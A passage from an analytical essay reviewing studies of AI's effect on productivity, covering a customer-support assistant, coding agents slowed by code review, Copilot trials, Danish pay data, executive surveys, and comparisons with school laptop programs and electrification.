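*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company that was introducing an AI assistant. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, used chat to answer technical questions from small American businesses. The assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. Customers never saw the suggestions, and workers followed only about 38 percent of them.

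The company introduced the assistant in stages, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Two people ran all the training sessions and the budget limited the number of licences, so colleagues on the same team got access in different months. In an average team, 5 percent of staff had the assistant in October 2020 and about 70 percent had it by January. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, with staff who did not yet have the assistant as the comparison group.

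Before the assistant, staff resolved an average of 1.97 customer issues an hour. Access raised that by 0.30, or 15 percent, and the gain appeared in the first month and lasted. The average chat fell by 3.7 minutes, from 43 to 39.3, which would let someone taking one chat at a time handle about 9 percent more. Staff also handled more chats at once.

Simply comparing staff with and without the assistant would have made its benefit look about three times as large. Staff with access resolved 2.5 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for staff who never had access, a gap of 47 percent. But the staff with access had been resolving 2.0 an hour before they got it, and support staff improve with experience anyway.

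Managers chose who got access first, and they might have picked people who were about to improve. To check this, the researchers used the date when anyone on a person's team first got access, which managers could less easily match to individuals. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 issues an hour, or 28 percent. The company had also run a pilot with about 50 people in which a lottery decided who got access. Records of who was in the comparison group were missing, but the 22 people who won access improved by about as much as staff in the main study. Neither check suggests that managers' choices inflated the 15 percent estimate.

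On average, quality did not fall as work sped up. The share of chats that ended with the problem solved rose 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, and customer satisfaction barely changed. Neither change was statistically significant. Customers were also politer and asked for a manager less often.

The least skilled fifth of staff gained most, resolving 36 percent more issues an hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more issues an hour than before, and the share of issues they resolved and their customer satisfaction fell slightly. New staff who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach that level. Some weak performers would have recovered from a bad few months without help, but then the best performers should also have slipped back towards the average, and the researchers found no strong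 sign of that.

Some of the gain seems to have been skill that people kept. When the software failed and stopped offering suggestions, staff who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The effect was larger for people who had used it longer. Studies of AI at work rarely include such a test of unassisted performance.

The assistant ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT that companies were using two years before ChatGPT came out. Current models are far more capable, so the 15 percent figure is a poor forecast of what a company would gain from AI today. The study also covers one company and has no data on the company's overall demand for labour, so it cannot show whether the company saved money.

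### From code to finished software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could also use difference-in-differences.

Their estimates for coding agents were:

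| Measure | What it counts | Change after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Lines of program text added | +30% |
| Commits | Small sets of changes that a programmer saves together | +20% |
| Pull requests | Larger sets of changes submitted for a colleague to review | +23% |
| Resolved issues | Tasks on the team's list, counted once the code is in use | Small and not significant |
| Completed epics | Whole features or projects | Small and not significant |

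The first three measures count intermediate output, and the last two count finished output. For finished output, the data rule out a gain above 12 percent. Earlier AI assistants, which mostly suggested code as programmers worked, had smaller effects on code and no significant effect on finished output either.

Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. A reviewer reads each pull request, then either asks for corrections or merges it into the project's main code. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports that after firms adopted agents, the time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49 percent, and reviewers left 35 percent more comments on each one. Firms responded by raising the share of workers who review code by 14 percent. By March 2026 about 80 percent of the firms had used some AI review, but AI wrote less than a quarter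 of the review comments.

Reviewers also asked for changes on a larger share of pull requests, up from 13 percent to about 25 percent, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article. The number of pull requests rose 23 percent, so a team that used to send back 13 out of 100 would now send back about 31 out of 123.

Pull requests did not get significantly larger, so the explanation may be that agents' drafts need more repair or that firms became stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton in an interview that after some AI-written code caused outages, new rules required a senior colleague to approve such code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects needed no more follow-up work per line than people's did. But that counts only work done after merging,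 so reviewers may already have caught the faults.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Even without slower reviews, faster coding would raise a firm's output by much less than it raises the amount of code. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours of work, of which 30 are coding and 70 are everything else, such as planning, review and meetings. If AI makes coding twice as fast, the feature takes 85 hours, and output per hour rises by about 18 percent:

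1 / (0.70 + 0.30/2) ≈ 1.18

If coding took no time, the gain would be only 43 percent (1/0.70). The 30 percent share is realistic. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25 to 35 percent of development work. At those shares, doubling the speed would produce a gain of 14 to 21 percent.

In Chen and Stratton's firms, code rose by 30 percent, far less than double. If that means coding became 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives:

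1 / (0.70 + 0.30/1.3) ≈ 1.07

The data are consistent with gains of up to 12 percent, so the firms may have gained about the 7 percent that this calculation predicts. A headline saying that AI produced no extra software would therefore overstate the study's findings.

Slower reviews could still cancel most of that gain. If review takes 10 of the 100 hours and grows by half, the 7 percent shrinks to about 2 percent:

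1 / (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.30/1.3) ≈ 1.02

This is only an illustration, because the 49 percent increase includes time when a pull request sat waiting and nobody was working on it.

The calculation also assumes that people can spend the hours they save on other parts of the job. That assumption fails if only a few people are allowed to approve code. The junior engineer's project had one approver, who could review the engineer's work about once a week. If a firm's reviewers can handle 100 pull requests a week and programmers start submitting 123, the firm still merges 100, and the queue grows by 23 every week.

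*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, made 2.8 times as many commits as they would have without AI. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects but published only 1.3 times as many releases, which are numbered versions packaged for use.

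From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily extra code can stand in for the human work that comes after it. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, and a value of zero means that it cannot stand in at all. Their estimate is 0.25, while the 18 percent calculation is equivalent to assuming 0.5. Using 0.25 for a single step, doubling the speed of coding gives:

(0.70 + 0.30 × 2⁻³)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.11

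where the −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. The gain falls from 18 to 11 percent because their model keeps the amount of human effort in later steps fixed, so nobody moves from coding to review. Instant coding would add only 13 percent.

A 30 percent rise in releases is still a gain in finished output, and it is larger than any gain consistent with Chen and Stratton's data. Many developers with public projects may be able to release software without a colleague's approval. Developers may also start using AI just as they begin a project they plan to release, and matching on past activity would not fully correct for that.

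Released software may also go unused. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in three of four large app marketplaces, but total use of apps in the first three months after release had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

### Objections to the software result

Firms chose when to adopt agents, so the result depends on the assumption that early and late adopters would have followed parallel trends without them. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and small trials take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. That is plausible, but a firm might buy agents because its projects are falling behind, which would hide a benefit. A firm that buys them as it begins a large new project could show a rise in code that the agents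 did not cause. All the firms are Jellyfish customers and may track their engineers' work more closely than most firms do.

Issues could have become bigger, in which case resolving the same number would mean more finished work. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time did not change. This makes a large shift unlikely, though the predictions may not capture improvements in testing or documentation. Jellyfish, discussing an earlier version of the paper, suggested that engineers may be spending the time they save on such improvements.

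Finished output per engineer could also have risen if firms had produced the same software with fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in a firm's total staff, but for engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent. They therefore cannot rule out a 10 percent fall in the number of engineers, which would raise output per engineer by about 11 percent (1/0.90) if the firm still resolved the same number of issues.

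The data end in March 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since. Better agents might write code that needs fewer corrections, or take over more of the review. They might also produce even more code for the same reviewers to read.

Firms can reorganise review too, though they often do so late. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that aimed in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and did so in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated tools reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. But engineers did not have to undo or fix merged code more often than before.

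The review bottleneck at that company loosened within a year, but merged pull requests are still intermediate output. They were also the official target, which gave engineers a reason to produce more of them. Engineers do not seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the added pull requests were larger than before. The company did not limit staff use of commercial AI coding tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

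### Why support staff finished more

At the support company, one person usually handled a customer's problem from first message to solution. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that staff worked individually and that the quality of one person's work did not directly affect anyone else's. Staff checked each suggested reply when deciding whether to send it, so faster replies did not create a queue for someone else.

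The assistant also helped with most of the job, from working out what was wrong to writing the answer. Suppose AI makes the tasks it helps with 15 percent faster. If those tasks take up 90 percent of a support worker's time, output rises by about 13 percent. If they take up only 30 percent of the work on a software feature, it rises by about 4 percent:

support: 1 / (0.10 + 0.90/1.15) ≈ 1.13

software: 1 / (0.70 + 0.30/1.15) ≈ 1.04

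Differences in measurement probably also explain some of the contrast. The support study estimated the gain per hour for people who had access to the assistant. Chen and Stratton measured the output of whole firms, including engineers who rarely or never used agents. If half of a firm's engineers finished 15 percent more work and the rest were unaffected, the firm's output would rise by only 7.5 percent, a gain too small to distinguish from zero in their data.

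The support company also had many new staff, who had the most to learn from the assistant, and it let them send replies without review. If it had required a supervisor to approve every AI-assisted reply, as some software firms now require a senior engineer to approve AI-written code, customers would have had to wait for that approval, and much of the gain would probably have disappeared.

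## Office assistants: reported time savings against payroll and company data

Support work can be measured in cases resolved per hour, but most office work has no such unit. A civil servant might spend a morning on email, a meeting and half a briefing note, and nobody can say how much output that was. Researchers who study AI assistants in offices have therefore used proxies for output, such as minutes saved, pay, or what executives believe. Staff usually report that the tools save them time, but researchers have found it much harder to detect corresponding changes in pay, working hours or company results.

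### Microsoft Copilot at 66 firms

The best evidence on time comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams, Word and other Microsoft programs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A lottery within each firm decided who got a licence. Microsoft asked the firms to keep to the draw for six months, though some workers who lost it got a licence anyway. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the data come from the software's logs rather than workers' estimates of their time.

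More than 90 percent of workers with a licence tried Copilot, but the average one used it in 41 percent of weeks. Firm averages ranged from 6 to 75 percent. A worker's firm predicted use better than the worker's industry or earlier habits did. Training or management may explain that, but the researchers had no data on either.

| Measure | Average before | Effect of the offer | Effect on regular users |
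|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours, hours a week | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Email threads answered a week | 13.6 | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Teams meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Documents completed a week | 0.76 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Hours from start to finish of a shared document | 288 | −42 | −73 |

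Workers with a Copilot licence spent 11 percent less time on email, yet answered about as many threads and took no longer to reply. This suggests they saved time, but the logs may overstate how much. An email session ends only after 15 minutes without opening another message, so someone who glances at a message every ten minutes for an hour is recorded as spending the whole hour on email. If Copilot led people to read the same messages in one go, their recorded time would fall by more than the time they saved.

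The 3.6-hour estimate for regular users assumes that people who used Copilot less often saved nothing. Dillon and colleagues defined regular users as those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. The lottery raised the share of such users by about 36 percentage points, and dividing 1.3 hours by 0.36 gives 3.6. In a later version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues counted everyone who used the tool in the second half of the trial, about 80 percent of those offered it, and estimated the saving at two hours. A firm that buys licences for its whole staff should still expect a saving closer to 1.3 hours.

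Workers did not spend less time in meetings, although they used Copilot most in Teams. The 95 percent interval for the change in meeting time runs from roughly zero to ten extra minutes a week. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report by Dillon, Jaffe, Peng and Cambon, suggests that better summaries may make meetings more useful, which might lead people to hold more of them. Dillon and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that workers can change how they handle their own inbox but need others to agree before changing a meeting.

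There is less evidence on documents because fewer than half the workers used Word regularly. Workers with a licence finished shared documents sooner, but the number of documents they completed did not clearly change. An increase of up to 10 percent would fit the data.

None of these figures measures output. The logs record when someone opened a document, but not its contents or quality. Workers with a licence also gained 1.4 hours a week of what the researchers call concentration time, defined as blocks of at least half an hour during the working day with no email activity. Workers may have spent that time working on hard problems or taking a lunch break.

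The trial also provides little evidence about what happens when a whole company has the tool, because the median worker had only one close colleague with a licence.

### Two British evaluations

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British government employees tried the same product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Across the whole trial, staff reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Government Digital Service, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025), or about 6 percent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. GeekWire translated this into roughly two weeks a year.

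The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own part of the trial and reached a much less favourable conclusion. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025), the department found small time savings on most tasks, with the largest in written work, but "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity". Some tasks took longer with Copilot.

The department's 1,000 licences were part of the cross-government trial, according to Thomas and Woolgar's *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (2025), so neither the product nor the period can explain the difference. The two evaluations measured different things. The 26 minutes is the staff's own estimate of time saved. The department also used diaries, interviews and usage records, and watched people do set exercises, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. This let it check the quality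 of the work. For example, Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that staff with Copilot made PowerPoint slides seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Staff answering a questionnaire about minutes saved could easily count those seven minutes and leave out the corrections.

The department's finding is not evidence that Copilot failed to raise productivity, though some headlines came close to saying so. Only about 300 participants agreed to let the department analyse their data, and a ministry has no obvious count of finished work to compare before and after. About 70 percent of the licences went to volunteers, who were probably keener than average. The department chose recipients for the other 30 percent at random to get a representative mix of roles and grades, which made the users more typical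 but did not show what they would have done without Copilot.

A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An evaluation of DWP's Microsoft Copilot 365 trial*, compared users with non-users. Users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. But the department did not assign licences at random and had no ratings from before the trial, so users may already have been happier at work before they got Copilot.

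### Danish pay records

If AI made office workers far more productive, their pay or hours might change. Researchers can check this in Denmark by linking survey answers to official records of both. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, including accounting, software development and customer support. Using difference-in-differences, the researchers found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out average effects above 1 percent (FlowingData, 2025).

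The newest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, March 2026), extends the results to two years after ChatGPT's launch. Average effects on pay and hours are still close to zero, and the data rule out average effects above 2 percent. By then, most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive.

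An updated abstract for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* adds that the result holds for heavy users, early adopters and even workers who reported large gains. Those workers may have overestimated their gains, or the gains may be real and their employers may be keeping the benefit. If a chatbot makes someone 3 percent more productive and the employer passes on a third of that as higher pay, earnings rise by 1 percent, which is too little for the study to detect. Recorded hours are also a poor measure of time savings, because a salaried worker who finishes early on Friday usually has the same hours on the payroll.

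The Danish records are therefore strong evidence that chatbots had not changed average pay or hours much by late 2024, but much weaker evidence about productivity. Workers and firms chose whether to adopt chatbots, so the estimates assume that pay and hours would have followed parallel trends for adopters and non-adopters had neither group used them. The estimates also cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's launch, before most offices had agents that could carry out long tasks.

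By contrast, an American study, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025), found that after ChatGPT came out, earnings rose in the occupations with the most work that AI could affect. It used a version of difference-in-differences that weights less exposed occupations to match the earlier trends of the most exposed ones. But it measured exposure by occupation, so the workers whose pay rose may not be the ones who used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard know who used a chatbot, which makes their evidence on its effects more direct.

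### Where the saved time goes

A worker who saves half an hour may not use it to produce more. In the Copilot trial, 0.3 of the 1.3-hour reduction in email time came from outside working hours. That part of the saving adds nothing to output, though it benefits the workers, and an employer might value it if fewer of them quit.

Some of the time saved goes into work that the AI creates. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers had taken on new tasks in overseeing AI, integrating it into their jobs, and generating content. Overseeing AI may be necessary, but an hour spent checking a chatbot's draft has to be subtracted from the time the draft saved. Other workers may use the time to do the same job more carefully, an improvement that neither payroll records nor a count of documents would show.

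Savings can also come in pieces too small to use. Twenty-six minutes a day might be a single free block, or it might be two minutes saved on each of 13 emails. The two-minute savings are more likely to go unused between other tasks.

Modest leakage at each stage adds up. If staff really save 26 minutes a day, a quarter of it falls in the evening, and half of the rest goes into checking or longer breaks, then about ten minutes are left for extra work:

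26 × 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 10 minutes

That is about 2 percent of the working day, compared with the original 6 percent, and nobody has exaggerated anything.

### What executives report

Executives see the whole company, so they might notice gains that individual records miss. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. An earlier abstract of the paper put the share reporting no effect at over 80 percent, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the overall finding that most reported none.

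These reports are good evidence against a widespread transformation. They are weak evidence against the sort of gain that AI might plausibly have produced by then. Suppose 30 percent of a firm's staff use AI and each gets 4 percent more done. The firm's productivity rises by:

0.30 × 4% = 1.2%

Losing one big customer could easily hide a change of that size, so an executive who saw nothing would reasonably answer "no effect". The executives had a harder judgment to make than METR's developers, who misjudged AI's effect on their own speed. The executives also had little experience with the tools, which they used for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The US executives answered in November 2025 about the previous three years, most of which came before the strongest current tools existed.

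The average effect can be above zero even if nine in ten firms report no effect. If the remaining tenth had gained 10 percent each, the average gain across all firms would have been 1 percent.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. They also expected it to raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Together, these imply a gain of about 1.5 percent in output per worker (1.008/0.993), which is consistent with their productivity forecast. Roughly half of the expected gain would come from having fewer staff. Employees instead expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

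The forecast of 1.4 percent is less than half a percent a year, which is small compared with AI companies' claims. It is also close to the 1.2 percent in the example above. If executives could not see a gain that large in the past three years, they may not be able to see one in the next three. Gains may lag investment, which would give executives some reason to expect more than they have seen, but their forecasts are not evidence of such a lag.

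Another survey of American executives had more positive results. Waddell and Weitz, of the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, report that executives perceived productivity gains, but that measured gains were smaller. That gap is a good reason not to treat either survey as a measurement of productivity.

### Official figures from Britain

Official surveys can establish how many firms use AI, though even that is not straightforward to measure. According to Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), the share of businesses with at least ten employees using some form of AI rose from about 12 percent in September 2023 to about 35 percent in June 2026. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, the share was 49 percent.

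These figures are far below the 69 percent that Yotzov and colleagues found. Their number covers four countries, and the surveys may differ in which firms they reach and how they define AI use. A firm where two people in marketing have a chatbot subscription could truthfully say that it uses AI or that it doesn't. We can learn very little about how much work AI is doing from adoption figures that depend this much on the survey.

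ONS data also show that 4 percent of businesses using AI said it had reduced their headcount, according to The Next Web. That fits the Danish results on hours, but it doesn't rule out a slower reduction in which firms stop replacing people who leave, without attributing this to AI.

The British government published a more detailed survey in October 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Interviewers telephoned a representative sample of businesses between January and April, completed 3,503 interviews, and followed up with 50 longer ones. The survey covered adoption, operating costs and productivity. It revisited the topics of a first survey in early 2025, so the government can track how businesses' answers change.

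A representative sample solves the problem of hearing only from enthusiasts. But the department describes the effects on businesses as "self-reported" in its summary of the *AI adoption survey 2026*, so these findings have the same weakness as the executives' answers.

### The claim that 95 percent of AI pilots fail

The best-known figure on AI in companies is much less encouraging. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from the NANDA project at MIT's Media Lab, states that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on $30–40 billion of investment in generative AI. People often repeat this result as a finding that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail.

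The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, according to PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail*. None of these is a random sample of companies or pilots. Public announcements rarely include a project's effect on profit, and people at a conference can only report what they know about their own firms. If the 5 percent came from the 52 organisations alone, that would be two or three organisations. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 16 percent.

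The wording matters even more than the sample. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a narrower sentence from the same report, that "just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value", while most of the rest have no measurable effect on profit and loss. This doesn't mean that the other pilots returned nothing. A pilot that saves $100,000 has a return even though it falls short of millions, and a return that nobody has measured could be positive, negative or zero.

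Most pilots are also too small to show up in a company's accounts. If 50 people on salaries of $80,000 each save 5 percent of their time, the time is worth $200,000 a year. At a company with revenue of $1 billion, that is 0.02 percent of revenue, and the saving appears in the accounts only if the company spends less or sells more as a result.

One version of the claim is about organisations and the other is about pilots. Suppose 100 companies each run 20 pilots, and at each company 19 fail while one earns more than all 20 cost. Then 95 percent of pilots have failed, but all 100 companies have made money.

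## Which failures recur, and where AI differs from laptops

The eight cases gave people very different tools, and the gains stopped at different points between access and results:

| Case | What people got | What it replaced | Outcome measured | Result | Last step with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Peru | A laptop per pupil, no internet | A little lesson time | Exams and school records over ten years | No gain in maths or reading | Use |
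| One-to-one programs, US and Sweden | Laptops or tablets, often with training | Textbooks, paper exercises, computer labs | State and national tests | Maths gains in Texas and Mooresville, none on average in Sweden | Access in Los Angeles, use in Sweden, retained skill in Texas and Mooresville |
| India and Romania | Practice software or a home computer | Lessons, free time, reading or homework | Tests in India, school grades in Romania | −0.57 to +0.37 SD in maths in India, lower grades in Romania | Use in Romania and the first Gujarat trial, retained skill in the others |
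| Tennessee | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Other remedial maths, often on software | Standard maths test | +0.06 SD | Retained skill, barely, for the package; light use for the tutor |
| Turkey, Sierra Leone, Maryland | AI chatbots | Solo practice, ordinary lessons, no set activity | Exam, outside test, course grades | −17% or about zero, +0.26 SD, −0.37 SD | Assisted performance in Turkey, retained skill in Sierra Leone, access in Maryland |
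| METR's developers | AI coding tools | Coding without AI | Time per task | 19% slower in early 2025, unclear later | Use in early 2025 |
| Support and software firms | A reply assistant, coding agents | Unaided replies and coding | Issues resolved, code, completed features | 15% more issues an hour; 30% more code, no clear rise in finished software | Finished output in support, assisted performance in software |
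| Offices | Copilot and other chatbots | Unaided email and writing | Software logs, pay, executives' answers | 1.3 fewer hours of email a week, no clear change in pay | Assisted performance |

The office gains may have gone further than researchers could measure, because most offices have no count of finished work.

### Patterns that laptops and AI share

Buyers of laptops and AI have treated delivery as success. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who co-founded Microsoft Research India, calls this the "myth of scale". In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, Toyama (2011) points out that buying 100,000 PCs is much easier than educating 100,000 children, so projects grow before anyone has confirmed that they work. The World Bank's *Supporting cost-effective AI adoption in education* blames fear of missing out for many attempts to deploy AI before schools know what it costs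 or who benefits.

Hardware alone has a poor record beyond Peru and Romania. VoxDev's *Using EdTech in the classroom* also lists null or negative results from Uruguay, Honduras, Costa Rica and China. Olsen and Thomas cite an expert panel that reviewed more than 13,000 studies and listed devices without changes in teaching among its "bad buys" for poorer countries. By contrast, the most consistent gains in VoxDev's review came from software that gave each pupil practice at the right level, as Mindspark did in Delhi.

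Low use is also common to laptop and AI programs, and fixing technical problems may not be enough to raise it. Pupils rarely wrote to Khanmigo even though it was one click away. Use was much higher in Sierra Leone and in the supervised schools of Uttar Pradesh, where an adult had the job of running fixed sessions.

Mooresville's leaders, METR's developers and the pupils in Turkey were all confident before anyone had good measurements. More experience with the tools would probably not have corrected them, because they could not see how they would have done without the tools.

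Computers also took time from useful activities, such as good lessons in Gujarat and reading in Romania. AI can displace useful activity even when the timetable stays the same. Turkish pupils who asked a chatbot for the solution spent the whole session on maths, as everyone else did, but did less of the thinking.

Some gains did not show up in the outcome that buyers cared about. In Delhi, pupils learned maths that was below the level of their school's exam, so an exam with easier questions would have revealed the gain. In software firms, the extra code was not reviewed and did not become finished software, so a better measure of finished software would not have shown a gain.

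### Patterns that appear only with AI

In Turkey, pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved more exercises but learned less. None of the laptop evaluations found that combination. Pupils could waste time on a laptop, but it rarely did their maths for them, so teachers were less likely to mistake the computer's output for a pupil's own work.

METR's second trial ran into another new problem when developers refused to work without AI. The laptop studies lost schools and pupils for many reasons, but none reported losing people because they were unwilling to go back to paper.

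Coding agents made extra work for colleagues by lengthening the queue for human reviewers, and office computers had done something similar earlier. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, describes how personal computers brought new data-entry and reporting tasks and more demand for technical support. The laptop cases don't show this problem, probably because they took place in schools, where a pupil's work seldom holds up anyone else's.

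### The amplification argument

Toyama attributes many of these failures to the way technology multiplies the capacity and intent that are already there, rather than adding a fixed benefit wherever it goes, as people tend to assume. Suppose software raises whatever a class would have learned by 10 percent. A class that would have learned 0.50 SD in a year gains another 0.05 SD, a class that would have learned 0.05 SD gains only 0.005 SD, and a class where nobody is teaching or trying to learn gains nothing.

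On this view, handing out technology tends to widen gaps between rich and poor, even if everyone gets the same machine. Richer people can better afford to maintain and replace it, and companies design products for them. They also have more skills and contacts to use with it. In Toyama's example, if a researcher and a poor farmer from a remote village each had 24 hours and an internet-connected PC to raise money for charity, the researcher would almost certainly raise more. People also differ in what they want from a computer, and many want entertainment. Toyama does not blame them, since office workers don't spend their evenings on career advice either, and someone who has done 14 hours of menial labour has more reason to want a rest.

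Toyama's main example is the telecentre, a room with internet-connected PCs in a poor community. Enthusiasts wanted one in each of India's 640,000 villages. One telecentre arranged a video call with an expert who rescued a farmer's okra crop, saving him more than $100. But most telecentres could not cover their running costs, and many closed within months or years. The few that did well usually had a devoted nonprofit or a talented entrepreneur behind them. Similar PCs in American public libraries, with better-educated users and stronger institutions, are generally thought to have done some good.

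Toyama concedes that research on telecentres was limited in rigour, and a talented entrepreneur may choose a better village. The Uttar Pradesh lottery for supervisors is stronger evidence that the same software has more effect where someone is responsible for its use. Other results fit the same pattern. Stronger pupils gained most from Gemini in Sierra Leone, and Swedish laptops helped children of educated parents relatively more. The Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All* (2026), a podcast with the MIT education researcher Justin Reich, describes a history in which new classroom technology usually brings modest gains that favour affluent schools.

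Two results do not fit Toyama's view that technology cannot substitute for missing capacity. In customer support, an AI assistant helped the least skilled staff most. In Rajasthan, Mindspark replaced some lessons and pupils learned more. Evidence from school internet in Peru is mixed. Kho and colleagues found signs of larger early gains in schools with better-qualified teachers, as Toyama would expect, but also in schools with more pupils per teacher, where the internet may have made up for limited teacher attention. Neither difference was statistically significant.

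A defender of amplification could reply that the support assistant amplified the company's capacity, not the individual worker's. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) suggests that such a tool lets less experienced staff draw on established knowledge, and somebody at the company had to have that knowledge. It also cites work by Babina and others that found gains from AI investment concentrated in larger firms. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because after any success one can find some capable person or institution that the technology amplified. Anyone who uses the theory to predict results should say beforehand whose capacity matters. If it is the individual worker's, the support study is strong evidence against the theory.

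A safer claim is that a tool helps little when something else is the bottleneck. In a forecast for ICTforAg (2023), an online event about farming technology, Toyama expected AI to make well-resourced farms more efficient but to do little directly for poor smallholders, who lack money and other basics. By the same reasoning, a support assistant would not help a scientist who is waiting for funding to run an experiment. But where knowledge is the bottleneck, AI may help the least skilled most, because it supplies what they lack. A good AI tutor can explain a mistake in subtraction to a child whose teacher is busy with another grade, which the laptops in rural Peru could not do.

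Intent is harder to supply, as the pupils who ignored Khanmigo showed.

### The argument for delay

Weak early results might also mean that people need more time. The best historical case for this is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David compared with computers. Edison introduced central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The share did not pass half until the 1920s, when manufacturing productivity surged.

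David links the surge to motors that drove individual machines. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor still ran its machines from the same shafts and belts. Once each machine had its own motor, the owner could arrange the floor to suit the work. But owners had little reason to rebuild plants that were still serviceable. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from the newsletter fasterplease, quotes David's 1990 article on this cause of the delay. Anyone who judged electricity by factory productivity in 1905 would have badly underestimated it.

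Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added an accounting reason in 2021, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to retraining staff and redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten workers are producing a better way of working, but the statistics don't count that as output. If output later rises to 115 units, measured productivity jumps, partly because of that unrecorded investment. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) reports their estimate that, by 2017, productivity was 15.9 percent above the official figure once such investments were counted.

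*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of a J-curve in AI. It used US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers covering 2017 and 2021. Factories that used more AI were less productive at first, by 1.33 percent for each standard deviation on an index of AI use. Early adopters that survived later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, each standard deviation of AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity over the four years.

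The condition about survival matters. Suppose ten plants adopt AI, and half end up 10 percent more productive while half end up 10 percent less. The average change is zero. If two of the losers close and drop out of the data, the average among the other eight is:

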